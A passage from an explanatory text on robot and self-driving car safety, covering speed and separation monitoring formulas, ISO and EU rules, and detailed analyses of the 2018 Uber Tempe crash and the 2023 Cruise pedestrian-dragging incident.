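It is also hard to say how much riskier work is without a fence. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving robotic arms in "collaborative applications", where people and robots share a workspace. But the claims go back to 2001, when hardly any factories had arms designed for this kind of work, and the category includes ordinary jobs such as welding and handling materials. Many of the claims probably involved conventional robots that somebody was standing next to, so the figure is not strong evidence against taking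 down fences.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Fences take up floor space and prevent a person and a robot from taking turns on the same workpiece. Manufacturers have therefore begun to install robots that work in the same space as people, as Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a NIOSH article. Some of these robots are light and slow enough that a collision should not injure anyone. For faster ones, designers can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track how close people are and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it.

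The robot has to start braking while the person is still far enough away. ISO set out how to calculate this distance in a technical specification of 2016, ISO/TS 15066. In slightly simplified form:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the reaction time, from when a sensor could detect the person to when the brakes engage. T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers in that time. C allows for how far part of a body can get past the sensor before it is detected, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

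Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person walks straight towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the speed designers assume if they do not measure it. The sensor is a laser scanner near the floor, which detects ankles but not an outstretched arm, so the designers allow 0.85 metres for reach. They allow another 0.1 metres for measurement errors.

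| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking steadily | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Reach past the sensor | assumed | 0.85 |
| Measurement errors | assumed | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.84** |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person's ankles are 1.84 metres away. Nearly half of that distance allows for the reach of the person's arms, which the scanner cannot detect. If an overhead camera tracked hands reliably and this allowance fell to 0.15 metres, the total would be 1.14 metres. Better brakes could reduce the distance by much less. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, by Sanders and colleagues, analysed severe injuries reported to OSHA and concluded that factories need guards and collision-avoidance systems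 that detect individual extremities.

The person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second until the brakes engage, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time brings them 0.26 metres closer. A slow computer can therefore cancel out the benefit of a better camera.

A slower robot needs less distance to stop safely, so the control system can reduce its speed in stages as a person approaches, instead of stopping it at once, and raise it again when they leave. If the robot slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds and needs only about 1.26 metres. A robot in a busy aisle may still spend much of the day slowed down or stopped, which gives the factory a reason to set the distances as low as the calculation permits, or to switch the system off.

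The formula also assumes that people approach at a set speed. Somebody running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres while the robot reacts and stops, rather than the 0.64 metres the formula allows for, and could reach the arm while it is still moving. A heavier box can lengthen the stopping time, so designers have to measure that time with the heaviest load.

In Goseong, a working system of this kind would have kept the arm still while the technician stood next to it, whatever he was holding. To check that a box triggered the arm, he would have had to put the box in place and step back almost two metres. But technicians also service the safety sensors and may have to disable them to do so.

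### New rules for shared space

In 2025, ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, for the first time since 2011. The new edition includes the 2016 specification's material on shared workspaces, including speed and separation monitoring, so companies that follow the main standard can no longer treat that material as optional. It also states more explicitly which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be, and it covers cyberattacks that could affect safety.

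The revision also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", which covers the whole installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the people nearby. The standard made this change because an arm that can bump into people without hurting them is no longer safe when fitted with a knife.

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, the binding rules will come from the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The adopted text gave the date as 14 January 2027, but a correction in 2023 changed it.

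The regulation keeps the directive's rule about sensors and open guards. It adds that if a machine's behaviour changes through learning and it works with some autonomy, its control system must not make it act outside the task and space of movement that the manufacturer defined. Manufacturers must also protect safety-related software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption.

The EU requires an independent body to assess a product before it goes on sale if a safety function depends on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. This would cover a camera that keeps learning to recognise people and slows the robot when it detects one, but not a scanner that only measures distance. It is less clear how the rule applies to a network that stopped learning before the sale. It is reasonable to scrutinise a learned judgement about what is in front of the robot more closely than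 a distance measurement, because engineers can test a scanner's range with a tape measure but have no comparable test for whether a network will recognise a person in every posture.

### Where distance runs out

Keeping people and robots apart works very well in a factory. It protects people even when they do something the designers did not anticipate, because the safety system only has to detect that somebody is there. If the scanner stops the robot for a dropped jacket, the factory loses a few seconds of production. The robot can also stop almost anywhere without endangering anyone, as long as it keeps hold of its load.

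Keeping people away from robots works in a factory because the owner controls the building. The owner can put up a fence, train everyone who has a key, and forbid anyone to come within two metres of a moving arm. Robots in public spaces work around people who haven't been trained and can't be fenced out.

The calculation is impractical for a car in a city. Suppose a driverless car travels at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 6.7 metres before it brakes and 15 metres while braking, and in that time a pedestrian can walk 4.4 metres. The protective distance is therefore about 26 metres, before any allowance for measurement errors. A car that stopped whenever someone was that close would hardly move in a city, where it passes within a metre or two of people on the pavement. To drive there, it has to predict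 that they will stay on the pavement, and that prediction depends on how its software classifies them.

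## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software had predicted her path incorrectly for more than four seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

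The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. It published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software reported no faults. The street was dry and lit, and the car was inside its operational design domain, which included this route at night at up to 45 miles per hour.

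### A new label, a new object

The car had radar, cameras and a roof-mounted laser scanner called a lidar. The software labelled each object these sensors detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to assign the object a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

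The software predicted an object's path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. Whenever the object's label changed, as Herzberg's did repeatedly, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
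| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never predicted that she would walk across the road. After most changes of label, it predicted that she would stay where she was, because it could not calculate her speed from a single position. If a label lasted long enough for a second reading, the goal assigned to that label took effect, and the software predicted that she would travel up the road like traffic.

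The lane widths in the NTSB's final report allow an estimate of how useful the discarded history would have been. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median when the radar detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the kerb, so she had walked 3 metres in 1.7 seconds. Another 3.9 seconds at that pace would put her about 13 metres from the kerb, in the Volvo's lane. A program that kept her positions and ignored her label could have predicted a collision while the car was still 74 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes steady braking of 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. However, she might have paused to let the car pass, as pedestrians often do.

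About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to pass to the right of her. She was walking from left to right, so the plan would take the car towards where she was going. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan could no longer work.

Early coverage differs slightly on these details. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the system detected the emergency 1.3 seconds before impact and first labeled the pedestrian an unknown object.

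### People who cross between crossings

The *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the wrong predictions by noting that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took this to mean that the software could classify people as pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk. That reading is understandable, because both NTSB documents attribute the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk.

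According to the final report, the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. It never had a stable label for Herzberg, so it could not reliably make up for the missing goal this way. In ISO's terms, the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification and the unstable label was a performance insufficiency.

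Uber's staff anticipated that people would cross between junctions, but nobody had built this into the software. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

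### One second without braking

Uber's design defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate engineers call jerk. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression, holding back its planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account, the car did not alert her when the suppression began.

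After that one second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. Software under development sometimes detects hazards that don't exist, and without a check the car might brake violently on an empty road. A second of checking can filter out an error that lasts a few tenths of a second. But it also delays the response to every real emergency, and at this speed the car travels a long way in a second.

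The Volvo was travelling at 43.2 miles per hour when the suppression began, about 22 metres from the point of impact. By the time the suppression ended, the car had covered about 18.7 of those metres and slowed to 40.5 miles per hour. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

At Uber's braking limit, the car would have needed almost 27 metres to stop, so the software calculated that it could not avoid her. But braking at once would still have made the impact less severe. The estimates below assume that the car was already slowing and that its deceleration then built up to 7 metres per second squared.

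| Response at 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Suppress braking, as happened | 39 mph |
| Brake at once, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | About 30 mph |
| Brake at once, with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | About 22 mph |

The limit on jerk therefore mattered nearly as much as the delay. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes take more than a second to reach full force. Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, estimated that braking over the preliminary report's 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 miles per hour, similar to the figure in the last row, and given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

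### The safeguards that were left

The XC90 has factory-installed automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the driving software was in control. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from both systems.

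Volvo later simulated the crash with its own warning and braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo's system would have braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the benefit came from braking hard without waiting.

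Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, produced better evidence by repeating the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

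With Volvo's braking off and Uber's suppressed, avoiding a collision depended on the operator. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

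The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. She had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people get worse at monitoring a machine the more reliable it is, which psychologists call automation complacency. Uber had made such lapses harder to catch by cutting the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and although a camera filmed the operator, supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, the company had found 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know that this could happen.

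According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

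The operator could have prevented the crash and was breaking a clear rule, so it makes sense to name her first. But the same report concludes that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures. A more conscientious operator would have made this crash less likely, but the design would still have relied on someone to catch software mistakes they had little reason to expect.

### What Uber changed

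Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

Engineers also rewrote the parts of the software that had failed. It could now predict that a pedestrian would cross between crosswalks, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it would only reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on jerk to 20 metres per second cubed.

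Uber then ran the crash data through a version of the software from September 2018. It reported that the new version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. According to Uber, the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash. The claim is plausible, because even a simple projection of her path would have given nearly as much warning. However, Uber ran the test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an object to which nobody had thought to assign a goal.

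### Braking for whatever is there

A driver who notices a dark shape moving across the road will usually slow down before working out what it is. Software can do the same if it uses an object's position, size and movement to decide whether to brake, and uses the object's label only to refine its prediction of where the object will go. The car then has a reason to slow down for anything solid that is in its path or moving into it, including a fallen mattress or a person on a kind of scooter that didn't exist when the designers wrote their list of object types.

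The rule of braking for any object in the car's path depends on tracking the object continuously. If Uber's software had followed this rule but still discarded Herzberg's tracking history, it would have responded 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was partly in the car's lane, and gained only 0.3 seconds. With the history, it could have started braking almost 4 seconds before impact and braked much more gently.

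The drawback is that the cars would sometimes brake for nothing. Suppose the software wrongly detected an obstacle once every 100 miles. Uber's 50,000 trips around the 11.2-mile route come to 560,000 miles, so the cars would have braked needlessly about 5,600 times. Each time, a driver behind might have been too close to stop. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't give the causes, so these figures don't show how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

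Uber's effort to make rides comfortable may also have contributed to the crash. The technology news site The Information reported in May 2018 that Uber had tuned its software to be less cautious to make the ride smoother, according to Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber's fatal self-driving accident* (2018). Hot Air's *Self-driving Uber involved in fatal crash sensed pedestrian but did not react* (2018) quotes a passage in which riders in Waymo and Cruise cars, by contrast, described sudden braking with no threat in sight. The Information's report calls for some caution because it claimed that the software had ignored Herzberg as a false alarm, whereas the NTSB's data show that the software tracked her until the crash and mispredicted her path. Brad Templeton's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* compared the early leaks with the final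 report and found that the leaks were not very accurate.

Uber said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 miles per hour. That is encouraging, but fewer situations become emergencies at 25 miles per hour than at 45, because the car can stop in less than a third of the distance.

Designers can also make each mistake less harmful. Uber's software delayed its planned braking for a full second while it checked for a hazard. It could have braked lightly during that second, then harder if the hazard persisted, so that a false alarm would give a passenger only a small jolt. Runtime monitors involve the same choice between false alarms and missed hazards, but a car that brakes early can often postpone part of the decision until its sensors have taken more measurements. Early braking applies only before a collision, though, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi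 in San Francisco caused most of its harm by moving again after one.

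## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, knocking her into the lane of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which had nobody on board, ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet further with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors.

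Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) made both reports public in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the published version of its report has many redactions. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the two reports and judged the taxi's design much more harshly than Exponent did.

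### From green light to impact

The Nissan and the taxi waited side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the lane nearest the kerb. After the light turned green, the woman started crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk, in the taxi's lane | 5.5 mph |
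| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in front of oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves again | Up to 7.7 mph |
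| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

The taxi more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower taxi would have had more time to react when another car knocked her back into its lane.

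Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. The planner did not use this information because it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own.

Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds, just as she landed, would have stopped the taxi short of her, even allowing for the brakes' response time. The software sent the command about half a second later, so the taxi had lost only 0.5 mph when it hit her. No real system reacts instantly, but a command 0.2 seconds after she landed, followed by braking at 8 metres per second squared, would have reduced the impact speed to 11 or 12 mph.

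Exponent nevertheless concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian. Cruise went further when it announced the findings, writing that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent also thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. That is fair to human drivers, but Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the taxi's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the robot was confident in its prediction, then excuses the late braking because a human couldn't have done better.

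### Front or side

By the time the taxi braked, Cruise's software could no longer reliably classify the woman, but it treated the occupied space ahead as a possible person. This was an advantage over Uber's software, which would have treated an unidentified object as stationary.

The worst failure came after the impact. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes more than one way the cars were designed to respond to a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay put. The choice depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

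For this purpose, the software only distinguished large objects, such as motor vehicles, from everything else it hit. It treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable label had not contributed to what the taxi did next.

The woman's position contributed to the error. The software inferred the location of an impact from the object's tracked position just beforehand. She was lying so low and so close to the taxi that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidars used for this. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

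After a frontal impact with a person, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A side impact led to a milder response, which Cruise called an outermost lane stop. The published pages don't explain why, but presumably a person hit by the side of a car is next to it, so the car can leave the lane without running them over.

The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so even with the wrong diagnosis there was little reason for it to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software ruled out stopping there. Koopman accepts that the map contributed but thinks any such system must handle mapping errors, because they are inevitable.

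Cruise's designers had planned for the car to make an emergency stop after hitting a person, which was a good response. Their mistake was to make the stop depend on whether the impact was frontal or from the side, which the sensors were likely to get wrong. A collision can push a person under the car, where its sensors have the poorest view, just when the software has to choose a fallback. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would not have needed to know which type of impact it was.

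### A person who dropped out of the tracking

The taxi's sensors first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, and the software tracked her down the pavement and across two crosswalks. It lost track of her about 2 seconds before impact, as she tumbled over the Nissan, and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman writes that the software "essentially forgot that it had hit a pedestrian".

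Uber's software had discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Cruise's software stopped accounting for the pedestrian because the sensors could no longer follow her. Both cars' computers had already received the information they needed.

Koopman recommends that designers account for people the software has lost track of. The software could do this by storing a person's last known position and expanding the area where they might be as time passes. When the taxi restarted, 2.1 seconds had passed since the software last labelled the pedestrian correctly. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, she could have been anywhere within about 3.4 metres of her last position, or further if the taxi had pushed her along. The software would have to confirm that each part of that area was clear before driving into it. The lidars could not scan the space under the taxi,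 so the taxi would have to wait for somebody to look there.

This rule would be a nuisance if it applied all the time, because pedestrians constantly disappear behind vans and into doorways. It makes much more sense after a collision, when a missing person is probably close by and may be unable to move. In ordinary driving, a car still needs to keep some record of people who pass out of view, as Waymo found after one of its cars lost track of a police officer.

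A camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise hadn't trained it on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. Such pictures would be worth adding, but they would help only when a limb is visible. A rule based on the person's last known position would also work when the person is completely hidden.

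### Help that came too late

Contractors in Arizona assisted Cruise's taxis remotely, but only when a car requested it. Koopman writes that the taxi's software sent a request after the crash but began pulling over without waiting for a reply.

The taxi stopped for 0.05 seconds. Remote assistance connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, and by then the taxi could have been dragging the woman for around 3 seconds. The agents received a three-second video of the collision, but Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi had already begun to pull over when it arrived. In notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one agent described a pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and bumps that "you could see and hear". Quinn Emanuel could not interview that agent to confirm the account.

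If the taxi had stayed put after stopping, the connection would have been open about 3 seconds later. The agents might have needed another 10 or 20 seconds to understand what had happened, but the car would have been stationary and they would have had a video of a person on its bonnet. In a crash like this, a short enforced wait helps more than a faster connection, because no human could have replied within 0.05 seconds.

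The agents could also have called an ambulance, but Koopman found no sign that anybody working for Cruise did. A bystander called emergency services about 2 minutes after the crash. When responders arrived, they had to use the taxi's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

Koopman argues that Cruise removed safety drivers from its cars too early and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. Even a distracted one would probably have stopped the taxi from moving again, because noticing that a car has just driven over somebody does not require constant attention to the road. Safety drivers can be unreliable at spotting a hazard in time, as Uber's operator in Tempe was.

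### Why the taxi stopped after 20 feet

The taxi stopped dragging the woman because its wheels slipped. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, a front wheel spun because her body was holding the taxi back, and the traction control system activated. The left rear wheel's rotation also stopped matching that of the other wheels. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated mismatch put the taxi into a degraded mode that Cruise intended for malfunctions. Exponent says this triggered an "immediate stop". Koopman points out that Cruise describes the mode as slowing the car gradually, which fits the 3 seconds the taxi took to stop. The left rear wheel ended up on the woman's legs.

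Cruise had built this monitoring to detect failing equipment, and the equipment was working. The monitoring stopped the taxi only because the trapped pedestrian happened to affect the wheels much as a fault would. If she had been lying differently, the wheels might have slipped less and the taxi might have kept going.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the taxi had stopped after 20 feet, because the software could otherwise look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or one full block. One hundred feet is five times the distance the pedestrian was dragged, though the taxi might have found an acceptable place sooner.

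Designers could use the same signal deliberately. Unexpected resistance just after a collision may mean that something is caught under the car, so the software could stop the car at the first sign of slipping. In this crash, that would have shortened the dragging by up to 2 seconds.

### The trouble with a minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pull-over to bring a damaged or obstructed car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The industry's definition of that condition refers only to the risk of a crash, so a taxi parked at the kerb with a woman trapped under it could meet the definition.

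Koopman considers this strategy inadequate in complex situations, and in this crash driving to the kerb was more dangerous than staying put. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a manoeuvre does not minimise risk if the car doesn't analyse its surroundings, even if it happens to end in a minimal risk condition.

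*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that regulators have mostly concentrated on getting cars into this condition and have paid less attention to what happens next. EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave the condition only once the car's self-checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause has gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 goes further by always requiring human interaction before the car resumes operation.

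Neither rule would clearly have helped in San Francisco. Cruise's software treated the first stop as a pause on the way to a minimal risk condition, so a rule about leaving that condition might not have applied. A self-check based on the same tracking data could have repeated the wrong diagnosis. The rules would protect people better if only a human could end a stop that follows a possible collision with a person.

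A robotaxi can have good reason to leave its lane. Another driver may run into a stationary car, especially at night or just after a bend. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) documents that stopped robotaxis can also hold up traffic and ambulances. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. Koopman suspects that this criticism led Cruise to program the immediate pull-over, although the only motive given in the published investigation is reaching a minimal risk condition.

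The best available evidence on the danger of stopping in traffic comes from NHTSA's investigation of reports that Cruise cars had become immobilised. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) says this can increase the risk of a crash, depending heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it noticeable. None of the incidents the agency reviewed had led to a crash or injury, but the document does not say how many incidents there were, and stopping on a city street is much less dangerous than stopping on a motorway. NHTSA also warned, in its notice about the recall that followed the San Francisco crash, that further movement could injure someone or cause another crash.

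A rough calculation shows how low the chance of a trapped person should be before a car moves. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of another crash, and that dragging a trapped person does ten times as much harm as that crash would. Pulling over at once is then the better choice only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The figures are invented, and on a fast road the risk of waiting could be many times higher. But software that has just hit a presumed pedestrian and can no longer locate them could hardly rule out a trapped person with that much confidence. Koopman's recommendation of a brief wait for remote assistance therefore seems right for city streets. A minute's delay is also a much smaller nuisance to other drivers than a taxi that blocks a street for an hour.

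### No fault found

Exponent inspected the taxi, its recorded data and its maintenance history, and found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. That morning, technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed calibration tests after the taxi flagged its right front camera for recalibration. Exponent found no lasting problem with that camera.

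The finding of no faults is credible, but it doesn't mean the design was adequate. In the recall filing, Cruise described the post-collision behaviour as a defect and estimated that all 950 copies of the software had it. Koopman takes the lack of faults as a reminder that engineers must also look for functional insufficiencies, and this crash had several: the planner ignored a collision in the next lane, the tracker lost a person at close range, and the fallback relied on a poor estimate of where she was. The map error is harder to reconcile with the finding, since a wrongly labelled lane edge is an ordinary data mistake.

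### "Insane hypothetical"

Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". According to Koopman, other staff described the scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual. A woman stopped in front of a Nissan that didn't brake, tumbled over its roof into the next lane, and landed with one leg raised in a way that misled the lidars.

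Even without predicting that sequence, the designers could have asked what the car should do if it hit a person and couldn't tell where that person was. Cruise wrote in its recall filing that the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Somebody who had tripped, fainted or come off a bicycle would fit that description without being hit by another car first. Koopman also calls it "quite foreseeable" that pedestrians will be hit and thrown into other lanes.

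Kröger and Brettin distinguish hazards that designers could have foreseen but didn't consider from combinations of events that nobody could have imagined. For Cruise's engineers, the way the woman ended up in the taxi's lane may have been close to the second kind. Her being trapped under the car was a hazard of the first kind, and it was the reason the car did so much harm when it moved again.

Cruise's own estimate also weakens the claim that such failures are rare. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company said the problem could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 5,000 taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would cover 250 million miles, so it could average 2.5 to 25 such collisions annually.

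The crash came after Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. If the true rate were one per 10 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision by then would have been about 39%. At one per 100 million, it would have been about 5%. A single crash is weak evidence, and Cruise estimated its range because of that crash, but the crash gives no reason to favour the lower rate. A company that plans to run thousands of cars has to design for events that a single driver is unlikely ever to encounter.

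### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in November 2023 and changed the part that detected collisions and chose how the taxi responded. Cruise said the updated taxi "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident". It had already installed the new version in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service.

The filings don't describe how the updated software determined whether the car should stay still after a collision. The update may have located people more accurately, or it may have kept the car still after any collision that could involve a person. The second change would protect people in many more situations, because it would work even when the software misjudged the collision. Cruise had run extensive simulations of similar situations to estimate how often the problem might recur, but the only result it reported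 for the update concerned the original crash. The recall also covered only what the car did after a collision, so it did not address the late braking or the planner's failure to respond to the collision in the next lane.

By then, Cruise was in trouble over what it had disclosed. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, but in most of those meetings staff played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in several meetings. Cruise showed reporters a version that ended at the impact and kept telling them that the taxi had stopped immediately afterwards. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had intended to mislead regulators, but Smith argues that Cruise misled the public, at some point intentionally. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Vogt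 resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*). NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had ceased business operations and that none of its driving software remained in use on public roads.

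## Robots that stop and wait for help

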